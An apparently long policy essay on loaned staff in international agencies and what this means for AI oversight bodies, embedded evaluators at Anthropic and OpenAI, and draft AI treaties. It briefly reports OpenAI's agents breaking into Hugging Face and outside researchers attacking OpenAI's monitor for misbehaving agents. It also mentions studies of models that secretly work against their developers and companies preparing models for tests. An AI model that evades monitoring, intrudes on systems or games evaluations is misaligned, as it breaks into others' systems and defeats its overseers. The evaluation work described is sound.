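Fear of a recall could influence an agency long before anyone leaves. A manager with ten investigators from one lender, each on a month's notice, might delay a report that criticises the lender or soften its wording. The WHO case is poor evidence of this. In CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), the US government blamed the withdrawal on WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and the political influence of other members. These complaints were about the organisation as a whole, so a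 manager who had spent years avoiding offence to Washington would probably still have lost her American colleagues.

Research on international officials gives some indirect evidence of how lenders might influence an agency. *Limits of Expertise* (2026), a theoretical study of powerful states' influence, cites Clark and Dolan's finding that such officials implicitly adopt the preferences of the governments they answer to. *Review of donor-led assessments of United Nations system organizations* (Miranda Hita, 2025) found that competition for money sometimes leads UN agencies to accept onerous conditions. None of the agencies reviewed seemed to have a system for reporting the most significant conditions to its governing body. Some donors now want their own staff to join UN investigations. Unlike a condition in a funding agreement, a manager's worry that a lender will recall staff leaves no record.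 Researchers could look for its effects by comparing drafts with published reports, both in units that depend on one lender and in units that do not.

### A contest for influence

If loans and recalls can influence managers, governments have a reason to compete in using them. Urpelainen (2012), in *Unilateral Influence on International Bureaucrats*, models this competition. Governments decide whether to delegate a task to international officials, who have some freedom to decide for themselves. Each government can try to sway the officials with rewards or punishments, at some loss to itself, and governments foresee this when they decide whether to delegate. In these terms, the offer of a free expert is a reward and a recall is a punishment. The lender is trying to influence the manager who wants the expert, so the expert can be entirely neutral.

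Urpelainen argues that competition between governments for influence is as serious a problem as officials pursuing their own aims, which is the usual focus of delegation theories. This competition wastes resources, and a government that expects others to have too much influence may refuse to delegate at all.

An example with invented numbers, using a standard formula for contests, shows how this can happen. Two governments consider creating an agency whose work would be worth €16 million a year to them. Its officials would decide who benefits, and each government's share would depend on the influence it buys. The stronger government has experts ready to lend, so it gets three times as much influence for each euro. If it spends *a* and the weaker one spends *b*, the stronger government's share is 3*a* / (3*a* + *b*).

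When the two governments each spend €3 million, neither can do better by changing its own spending. The stronger government receives €12 million and keeps €9 million after costs. The weaker receives €4 million and keeps €1 million. Suppose each could get €2 million by working alone.

| Annual gain, in € million | Stronger government | Weaker government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete for influence | 9 | 1 | 10 |
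| Rules prevent the contest, and they share equally | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| They do not create the agency | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The weaker government would rather work alone than join and compete. The stronger one could bring it in by offering better treaty terms, such as an extra €2 million a year, which would leave them with €7 million and €3 million. This fits Urpelainen's conclusion that international agreements often favour the states that would lose the contest. A government may find it worth giving up some of the benefits so that the officials can keep their autonomy.

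Governments can also let officials decide less, even if this leads to bad policies. An inspectorate that must visit every site on a fixed timetable gives lenders less to influence than one that picks its own targets, but it is also easier to deceive.

Rules against buying influence would produce the largest total. But if the weaker government had no alternative and would join anyway, the stronger one would lose €1 million by accepting them and would want at least that much in compensation. The weaker government would gain €7 million and could easily afford this, but the stronger one might doubt that the payments would continue once the rules were in force. Urpelainen concludes that states can limit unilateral influence only if the disadvantaged state can credibly promise such compensation.

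The UN's 1997 restrictions do not fit this conclusion well, since developing countries won limits on staff loans without any obvious compensation to the lenders. The lenders may have valued the influence less than the model assumes, or they may have had other ways of getting it.

### Experts who stay at home

Powerful governments can get some of that influence by using their own experts without lending them to the agency. Member states usually let an international secretariat collect the facts and set out the options before they decide. The secretariat may then know more than they do and can steer them towards the option it prefers. Dijkstra (2015) argues in *Shadow bureaucracies and the unilateral control of international secretariats* that some governments guard against this by employing their own experts to study the same questions. These "shadow bureaucracies" are expensive. Dijkstra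 expects them mainly in strong states whose views differ from those of most other members, because such states have the most to gain from their own assessment.

His evidence comes from UN peacekeeping, including the mission to South Sudan in 2011. UN officials told him that the United States did not discuss its draft resolution, even informally, with the people who had planned the mission and would have to carry it out. A government with fewer experts at home would have found it harder to do without the planners' advice. The case illustrates the argument but cannot show how often this happens in other agencies.

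A ban on staff loans would not make governments equally influential, because it would leave these home experts in place. It could even widen the gap. A small country relies on the secretariat for analysis that the United States can produce itself, so it would suffer more if the ban left the secretariat with fewer specialists. After January 2025, WHO no longer had the help of the CDC's disease experts, but the United States still did.

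Still, an analyst in a national capital can criticise a secretariat's draft but cannot write it or open the agency's confidential files. A ban would remove the access that states get by placing staff inside the secretariat. Strong states also benefit from a capable secretariat. Dijkstra notes that the US State Department can use the UN's assessment to check what the Pentagon tells it.

### Would the work have happened anyway?

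Whether a loan distorts an agency's priorities depends on what the agency does with its own staff. For example, an office might have 100 investigators, 25 on each of four cases, when lenders send 20 more people to work on one of the cases.

| What the office does | Staff on the lenders' case | Staff on each other case |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loans | 25 | 25 |
| It leaves its own staff where they are | 45 | 25 |
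| It moves 15 of its own staff to the other cases | 30 | 30 |
| It brings in nine of its own staff to guide the new arrivals | 54 | 22 |

When lenders provide investigators for only one of the office's four cases, the effect on the other three depends on how the office responds. If it moves its own investigators to those three, every case can gain equally. If the loaned staff need so much guidance that the office takes people from the other cases to help them, those cases lose. If everyone stays in place, the other cases lose nobody, but staffing becomes more unequal across the four. Readers can't tell which of these happened from the number of loaned staff alone. The ICC would also need to publish how many of its own investigators worked on each case before and after the loans.

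The staff first loaned to the ICC for Ukraine probably allowed it to do more work. A war had just begun, evidence was disappearing, and the investigation division was already short of staff. Without lenders, the court would have sent a smaller team or taken people from other investigations. It is much harder to argue that the loaned public information officer added to the court's capacity, since the court would presumably have to pay for one if no government offered. The American experts at WHO may have done both kinds of work, some joining emergency responses that needed extra people and others doing routine jobs that WHO had come to leave to them.

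Amnesty International proposed letting the prosecutor borrow staff for a new investigation, as the UN can for a new mandate, but only as a last resort. He would first have to show that he had no money to recruit and had exhausted the court's contingency fund, which exists for unforeseen costs such as new investigations. He would also have to justify the loans in a separate public report each year. The rule would stop him from using free staff to avoid spending money the court already had. But it would also make the first weeks of an investigation depend on the contingency fund, which has a target of only €7 million and which the budget committee was already asking members to top up in 2022.

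An end date, like the one the court set for its secondees in Ukraine, would be a simpler safeguard. The court's 2026 list gives the experience, languages and skills each expert must have, but not how long the office expects to need each one.

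## Who lends staff to AI bodies today, and can companies be lenders?

The bodies that assess AI for governments are only a few years old, and they publish less about who pays their staff than the UN or the IAEA does. One of the newest, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports every year on the technology's opportunities, risks and effects. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three years. They come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, according to the United Nations Information Center. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* adds that the UN had more than 2,600 candidates for the panel, and that members serve in a personal capacity, so they do not formally represent their employers.

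A panel member who keeps her job at a university or an AI company is much like someone on loan. The UN does not appear to have published who pays for the members' time. The UN staff who support the panel come mainly from the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, where Germany offered to fund a JPO in 2026. There seems to be no public count of how many of the office's staff work on the panel, or how many of those are on loan or donor-funded.

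The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued a preliminary report in July 2026. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* objected that neither the report nor the documents on the panel's organisation address independence from industry or states. Serving in a personal capacity is a start, but it does not settle whether someone from a company that builds AI models should help judge their risks.

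The International AI Safety Report is a separate review chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations named people to an advisory panel. Its secretariat is part of the UK's AI Security Institute, so the UK government alone employs the staff who coordinate the report and, in effect, lends them to all the countries and organisations involved.

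The institute is part of a British ministry, which pays its staff from public funds. It has said it has more than 100 technical staff, but it does not appear to publish how many are on secondment or where they come from.

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces EU rules on the most capable general-purpose models, has reported having more than 125 staff. Like the rest of the Commission, it can take seconded national experts, but there seems to be no public count of how many it has. The loyalty surveys of such experts are therefore of limited use here, since outsiders cannot tell how much of the office's work these experts do.

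The office also buys expertise from outside. METR, a California non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has a contract to advise the office on the risk of losing control of AI systems, which provides a small part of its income. METR takes no money from AI companies, but they let it use their models extensively for free. It therefore depends on companies the EU regulates for access to the systems it studies.

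### When the lender owns what the inspectors examine

Nuclear inspectors also rely on experts whose employers have something to hide. But governments and their laboratories in many countries hold much of the world's knowledge of enrichment and reprocessing, so the IAEA can borrow a specialist from a state with no stake in a particular inspection. It has also spent decades training its own inspectors.

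Only a few companies train the most capable AI models. Anyone who knows how one of these companies monitors its models during training has probably worked there, and the models, code and records are on the company's computers. If the company lends that person to a body that oversees it, the company is paying one of its own inspectors.

The obvious safeguard is to keep lent experts away from their own employer's case, but they would then inspect only their employer's competitors. If five companies each lent two experts to an oversight body, the eight available to inspect any one company would all work for its rivals. Any of them could learn how the company trains its models, knowledge that may be worth billions of dollars. The company would have good reason to refuse them access, even if it had nothing to hide about safety.

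A company that lends experts also finds out what inspectors look for and which tests they trust. An AI company could use that knowledge to prepare its own models for a test. UNMOVIC had a milder version of this problem, because intelligence services could learn from its questions.

### How WHO and the European Commission treat such lenders

WHO has long dealt with companies whose products it judges, such as makers of drugs and baby food. It set its rules on lenders in the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which its members adopted in May 2016. WHO accepts no secondments from companies. Non-governmental organisations, philanthropic foundations and universities may lend people, but the resolution that adopted the framework set conditions for them:

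- WHO must need the person's specific technical expertise, and may not give them a managerial or sensitive post.
- It must announce the positions publicly and promote a fair geographical spread.
- The secondment may last no more than two years.
- WHO must mention secondments in its annual report on dealings with such organisations, and justify them.

Some of these conditions resemble the UN's 1997 limits on type II loans. WHO's main addition is to classify lenders by type, without relying on legal form alone. For example, WHO applies its rules for companies to any foundation whose governance and decisions are not clearly independent of companies.

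Under this test, an AI oversight body could not borrow staff from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. A foundation whose main donor owns shares in an AI company is harder to classify. It may pass if the donor has no say over its grants, although its money and the donor's investment have the same source. A university would usually pass, even if an AI company funds the borrowed professor's laboratory.

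WHO can refuse staff lent by companies and still find enough disease specialists, because public laboratories and universities employ plenty of them. An AI body with the same rule could not use many of the people who have trained a frontier model, unless they left their companies to join it. It could still borrow staff from universities and non-profit testing groups, who know how to examine models but have seen less of how companies build them.

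For some years the European Commission took some seconded experts from companies as well as from national administrations. Campaigners for lobbying transparency objected that firms were paying people who worked inside the institution that drafted the rules those firms had to follow. Under a Commission decision of November 2008, seconded experts must normally come from a public administration or an international organisation. The Commission can make exceptions, case by case, for independent universities and research organisations that do not distribute profits, and for employers that are in fact part of the public sector.

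The Commission therefore ended up close to WHO's position, though its rules leave less room for foundations and campaign groups. It still draws on industry's knowledge, since companies answer its consultations and sit on its expert groups. In those settings everyone knows whom the company representatives speak for, and they do not work inside the department writing the rules.

### Foundation-paid fellows in the US Congress

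Members of the US Congress have small staffs and few technical specialists, so they have long used fellows paid by outside organisations. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon's largest funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

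Critics told Politico that the fellowships gave one group of donors too much influence. Open Philanthropy was known for its concern about catastrophic risks from AI, and the critics feared that fellows would draw attention away from present harms such as biased software. Some also suspected a commercial motive, because people in this network favoured licences for powerful models, and such licences might protect leading companies from new competitors. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

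Horizon and its funder rejected this account. Horizon said it did not push a policy agenda through its fellows and aimed to supply technical expertise that government lacked. A fellow works for the congressional office, which decides whether to take her and what she does.

This reasonably answers the charge that the funder gives fellows orders, which Politico's report did not show. But a funder can still choose which kind of expertise to pay for, as JPO donors do. An office with a free fellow who has studied catastrophic risk, but none who has studied AI in hiring, will probably find it easier to write a bill on catastrophic risk. To show this effect, the critics would need to compare bills from offices with and without fellows, and allow for the possibility that members already worried about AI are the most likely to want one.

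A second route is for AI companies to help pay for staff through an intermediary. Politico reported in December 2023 that the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society, had placed six AI fellows in Senate offices with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The society said the companies had no part in choosing or placing the fellows. An intermediary like this removes the employer's influence over the individual, because none of the six had to return to a sponsor. But the offices still relied on the companies, which could stop funding the programme.

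### Anthropic and OpenAI invite evaluators in

Since September 2026 some experts have been moving the other way, into AI companies. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment.

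These embedded evaluators are the reverse of loaned inspectors. Their home organisation still employs them, but they work in the offices of the company they assess. The main risk to their independence comes from that company, which controls what they can see and whether they may come back.

Anthropic named its first partner, the consulting company Accenture, on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

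On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators independent. They said an evaluator should not belong to an AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture has difficulty meeting the second condition because, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, it has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025. A harsh report from Faculty, which Accenture owns, could therefore hurt Accenture's other work.

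METR comes much closer to the letter's terms, because it does not charge for its risk assessments and refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies. In August it said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is a lot for a non-profit, but only 7 per cent of what Anthropic expects to spend on the kind of evaluation it is developing with Accenture.

METR's critics also worry about other kinds of ties. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. In a field this small, it would be hard to find able evaluators who know nobody at the companies, but even someone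 with no financial interest may find it awkward to criticise a friend's work.

### What the terms allow

The evaluators' right to publish was the hardest point in the negotiations. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two people who knew of the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals, and the two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

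Ten days later Anthropic announced its terms with METR. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

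Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for evaluators. METR is at the top, and other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit that examines how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models. Their engagements differ considerably.

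| Evaluator and host | Task | Who pays | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Testing models and safeguards | Anthropic | Not settled when announced |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | METR | Narrow redactions, which METR can challenge |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Unclear | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert controls, over four months | Unclear | Redactions; limits on using what employees say |
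| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | METR | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training | Unclear | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

In every case the company chose the organisation that would assess it. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, each embedded Transluce staff member also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A state under IAEA safeguards can also turn down a proposed inspector, and in 2023 Iran barred several experienced ones. But Iran still had a duty to accept inspections, and the agency could propose other inspectors. An AI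 company that turned down an evaluator would have no duty to accept an assessment.

There is also little to stop a company from ending an arrangement altogether. Gyges notes that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank cannot send its supervisors away. Bad publicity would be a deterrent, and both companies signed a White House accord in September promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, and a company could meet it by using a different evaluator.

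### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Transluce, which agreed to the terms, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will see a handful of models, selected tests and a large number of records from earlier runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. If they disagree, they can go to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

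Access to people may matter as much as access to models. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's evaluators can talk to, and that the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

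Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by thezvi, describes these terms. It welcomes the assessments but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. It adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was one of the main purposes Amodei gave for embedding evaluators.

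Employees may hesitate to speak. OpenAI had recently fired three people who worked on safety, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside investigators. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. Korbak is not a neutral witness, because he is in a dispute with the company, but the published terms support what he says about access.

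Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) went further, arguing that a truly independent inquiry would not leave OpenAI the final say over so much of it. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The article also describes an earlier investigation, held after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Three outside researchers had only six days at OpenAI's offices, or at most 18 working days between them. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people.

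By comparison, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. If all six are there full time, that comes to about 500 person-days. Even with restricted access, the team should be able to check far more for itself.

By late November METR had listed no report as the product of embedded work, so it is too early to say what embedded evaluators will find. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but it presented them as external reviews, of a kind it had done before. On 22 October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to watch for misbehaving agents, and had found several new weaknesses. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is publicly known to have removed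 an evaluator.

Transluce was due to start at OpenAI in early December. It has promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

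## Which jobs in an AI oversight body could loaned staff hold?

OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own evaluators because no international body has the power to send them any. Academics, companies and political leaders began calling for an "IAEA for AI" in mid-2023. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), critics have raised three main objections to the idea: governments disagree about the risks, software is intangible, unlike nuclear material, and the IAEA has failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds that AI may develop faster than an institution can respond, and that private companies play a large role in it. None of these objections concerns who would work at the agency.

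### What the draft treaties provide

Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a ban on AI systems that take more than a fixed amount of computation to develop. States would negotiate a protocol for "investigation by independent evaluators within their borders". Articles I to XII do not define independence or specify who would employ the evaluators, and they leave the agency itself to later talks. A specialist on loan from a rival government or from a non-profit such as METR might qualify.

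The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking. It has drafted two versions of a treaty to prevent this. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the preliminary version from If Anyone Builds It, would create an agency modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. All members would pay dues on a scale derived from the UN's. They could also make voluntary contributions, but the clause mentions these only for safety research and for helping members build their own expertise, so donors would have less opportunity to pay for inspectors.

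The later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit AI training and track the chips needed for it. Only members of the coalition's Executive Council would pay dues, and at first those two countries would be the only members. They would then owe all of the dues, compared with 45 per cent at the IAEA, so the agency would depend on them even if it never borrowed any staff.

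The draft covers staff in more detail than Miotti's does. CTB stands for the Coalition Technical Body, which would do the daily work, and PRC for the People's Republic of China.

| Task | Staffing clause | Who supplies the people |
|---|---|---|
| Heading the technical body | A four-year term, renewable once; "The Executive Council can recall the Director-General" | The Executive Council appoints |
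| Approving medium-sized training runs | "explicit approval from inspectors representing the U.S. and the PRC" | Apparently the two governments |
| Deciding which research to restrict | "Each Party provides a representative to the CTB's Research Controls division" | Every member state |
| Watching high-risk organisations from inside | "embedded auditors provided by the U.S. and China" | The two governments |
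| Inspecting suspected sites | Inspectors whom the inspected and requesting states both approve | Lists that the technical body keeps with member states |
| Testing models | "by CTB officials" | The technical body |
| Finding that a state broke the rules | The Executive Council decides | Member governments |

No clause in the draft agreement covers recruitment, pay or secondment, and the draft has no equivalent of Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids staff to take instructions from governments. The "CTB officials" who test models could therefore be permanent staff or people on loan. The omission is understandable, since the draft leaves many details to annexes and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as one example of a possible agreement. But an annex on staffing would have to specify whom the agency's testers work for.

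Other plans would need different staff. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a rival proposal for an International AI Organisation, modelled partly on ICAO, which audits how states oversee aviation. If the new body worked the same way, its auditors would check national regulators and need access to fewer company secrets. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* describes a joint project to build human-level AI, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat. Someone on loan to such a project could take the AI's design back to the employer that lent them.

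*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Robinson's 2025 proposal for a UN-convened agency, which the United States and China would negotiate in time for it to start by 2028. The paper also warns that industry could capture such an institution. That risk is a reason to settle the staffing rules before companies start offering experts.

### Inspectors who represent their governments

Scher and colleagues would let American and Chinese inspectors openly represent their countries. An inspector from each country would have to be on site and approve any training run above 10²² arithmetic operations, about a week's work for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would generally be illegal. The inspectors' loyalty to the agency would not matter, because each would be there to guard against the other's government.

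Requiring both inspectors to approve a run works well against concealment but less well for honest developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each inspector misses a hidden violation 20 per cent of the time and wrongly refuses a harmless run 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the violation only 4 per cent of the time, but at least one refuses the harmless run 19 per cent of the time. Their mistakes may well be related, though. For example, an Indian company training a medical model would need approval from two governments that might both prefer their own companies to sell it.

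The arrangement also makes a recall unusually powerful. When the United States recalled its experts from WHO, WHO could do less. Under this draft, a government that recalled its inspectors could stop every medium-sized training run in every member state, because nobody could give its half of the approval. Owners could also have to switch off their chips, which the draft requires whenever the technical body cannot adequately verify their use. Stopping training is safer than letting it continue unwatched, but the two governments would gain a means of pressure that no other member has. The draft requires them to give 12 months' notice before leaving the agreement, but no notice before withdrawing inspectors.

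### Seven kinds of work

An agency with its own staff would have to decide which jobs loaned staff could hold. The table gives a rough judgement for seven kinds of work, based on what happened with loaned staff at the UN, the IAEA and other agencies.

| Work | Harm from bias | Harm from a leak | Harm from a recall | Need for rare skill | Loans the record supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | High | High | High | Very high | Specialists in mixed teams, under a permanent leader |
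| On-site inspection | Medium | High | High | Medium | People from many countries, on short agency contracts |
| Handling secret technical data | Low | Very high | Medium | Medium | None, except under close supervision |
| Security | Low | Very high | High | Medium | Brief tests of the agency's defences |
| Research and tool-building | Medium | Medium | Low | Very high | Many, if permanent staff check and install the tools |
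| Training | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Many |
| Final finding of compliance | Very high | Medium | Medium | Low | None |

**Model evaluation** is the hardest case. An evaluator might spend weeks trying to get a model to help design a biological weapon. If she fails, either the model cannot do it or she did not try hard enough, and a reader of her report may be unable to tell which. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI capabilities offer nothing equivalent to count or measure. A biased evaluator could skew the result by stopping early, without falsifying anything.

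The agency could not easily do without borrowed evaluators, though. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. Testing a model takes different skills from building one, and groups such as METR have trained people to do it, so the pool of evaluators is somewhat wider. The agency could divide the work by following the IAEA's limits on type A experts, who may not manage people or take decisions. A loaned specialist could design and run tests, and a permanent employee could decide when the team had tested the model hard enough. For the most important models, a second team with no one from the same lender should repeat the tests.

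**On-site inspectors** would mostly count chips, check seals and watch what enters and leaves a data centre. Colleagues can recount the chips, so an inspector's bias matters less than an evaluator's. Many data-centre technicians could learn the work, and UNMOVIC's method of putting trained specialists on short UN contracts would suit it.

A leak could be damaging even though the work is routine. The MIRI draft would have states declare where their chips are, and it lets governments, as a last resort, take "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware". A list of data centres with their layouts would be useful to anyone planning such an attack, so an inspected state has good reason to ask who employs the people who hold it.

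**Handling secret technical data** covers model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), training code and chip records. Once someone has copied a model's weights, the agency cannot get them back. Protecting these files takes care and good database skills, which an agency can hire for directly, so it has little reason to use loaned staff. The MIRI draft would have staff look at training data under supervision, with a log of who opened what.

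Those controls would offer little protection against the two leading governments. Under the draft, the technical body "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC", so neither government would need a loaned official to obtain the files. Another article lets the body give governments only a summary of test results and protects the models themselves. The negotiators would have to decide which article takes precedence, because a company in a third country would be far more willing to hand over its code under the more protective one.

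**Security** staff protect the agency's own computers, so they would learn where those are weakest, like the IAEA's cost-free access specialist. Banks and governments employ many people with these skills, so an AI agency should be able to hire its own. It could still borrow outsiders for a few weeks to attack a copy of its systems, as METR and Redwood did with OpenAI's monitoring.

**Research and tool-building** is a much better use of loans. Inspectors will need ways to tell whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one, and Scher and colleagues describe research on such checks as early-stage. If a lender recalls an engineer, the project falls behind, but inspections continue. The danger is a hidden weakness in the finished tool, like the antennas that American technicians reportedly put in UNSCOM's relay stations. An AI agency should have its own engineers read the code,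 rebuild the software from it and install the equipment.

**Training** carries the least risk. Someone who teaches inspectors how a data centre works needs no secret files, and if her government calls her home, the agency can postpone the course. The lender may still influence what inspectors learn to look for. A company's engineer, for example, might teach only the tests his company's models pass, so permanent staff should write the syllabus.

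**Making the final finding** requires authority more than rare skill. At the IAEA, inspectors' findings go to the 35-country Board of Governors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that the Board can then refer a state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

Staff make important judgements before anything reaches a board. When IAEA measurements show a discrepancy, the agency usually asks the state for an explanation first. It may repeat the measurements or request wider access, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). An official who accepts a weak explanation can end the matter there. The jobs reserved for permanent staff should therefore include deciding whether to close an unexplained result, as well as signing the report.

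Permanent staff cannot make the governments above them impartial. The MIRI draft requires consensus for the Executive Council's "proactive" decisions, with no exception for an accused member. Either the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself, and could certainly block a challenge inspection on its own territory.

### A hypothetical body of 200 people

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI oversight body has 200 staff, including 30 who evaluate models. Of the 200, 36 are on loan from one government, and 18 of those are evaluators. If that government recalls everyone it lent, the body loses 18 per cent of its staff but 60 per cent of its evaluators. If the evaluators worked in five teams of six, the 12 who remained could fill only two teams.

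A cap on each lender's share of the whole body would not prevent this. Under a 20 per cent limit, the government could lend 40 people, so its 36 would be allowed.

| Limit on one lender | Most people it could lend | Most evaluators it could lend | Fewest evaluators left after a recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent of the whole body | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 per cent of the whole body | 6 | 6 | 24 |
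| 20 per cent of each unit | 40 | 6 | 24 |

A cap on the whole body would have to be 3 per cent to protect the evaluators as well as the cap per unit does. That would keep out 34 people who might be useful elsewhere, for instance as trainers. A cap per unit is therefore better, as ACABQ thought in 1997. It also makes a cap on the whole body at the same percentage unnecessary, because a lender that stays below 20 per cent of every unit cannot exceed 20 per cent of the total.

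A manager could get round the rule by redrawing the units. If the 30 evaluators were merged with 60 inspectors, the 18 people on loan would make up exactly 20 per cent of the new unit. The rule should apply to everyone who does a particular kind of work, whichever unit they are in.

A limit on numbers can also fail to protect a scarce skill. The government might lend only six evaluators, but if they are the only ones who can test for biological risks, recalling them would end that work. Lenders may also act together, as the United States and Britain did when they withdrew their monitors from Ukraine. If three allies each lent six evaluators, they could again remove 60 per cent of the unit in a week. A second limit, on loaned staff from all lenders combined, would deal with this. At 30 per cent, at most nine people would be on loan, and the unit would keep at least 21 if all nine were recalled.

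The body would then have to hire 12 evaluators, because it could borrow only six instead of 18. At €250,000 each, including benefits, they would cost €3 million a year. A country that pays 0.1 per cent of the budget would owe €3,000 of that. The expense is small next to the cost of advanced AI, but members would have to vote for it, and they have often preferred free staff.

### What the protective rules would cost

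Caps are one of several rules an agency could adopt, and each has drawbacks. Older debates about loaned staff mostly overlooked the problem of security clearance. Governments vet people before trusting them with secrets, but an international agency has no security service to do this. Loaned staff may arrive with clearance from their own government, which is quick but leaves the agency relying on that government's judgment of its own nominee.

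| Rule | Speed | Pay | Secrecy clearance | Fairness to poorer states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent posts for core judgements | Slow to fill | Members pay salaries that compete with AI companies | The agency must arrange vetting | Their nationals can apply, but they share the bill |
| Pooled funds, in which donors do not choose people | Slower than accepting one donor's candidate | Donors pay | Vetting starts only after selection | Good, since the fund can pay for any nationality |
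| Limits by function | Delays in jobs closed to loans | More salaries from the regular budget | Fewer loaned people need it | Little direct effect |
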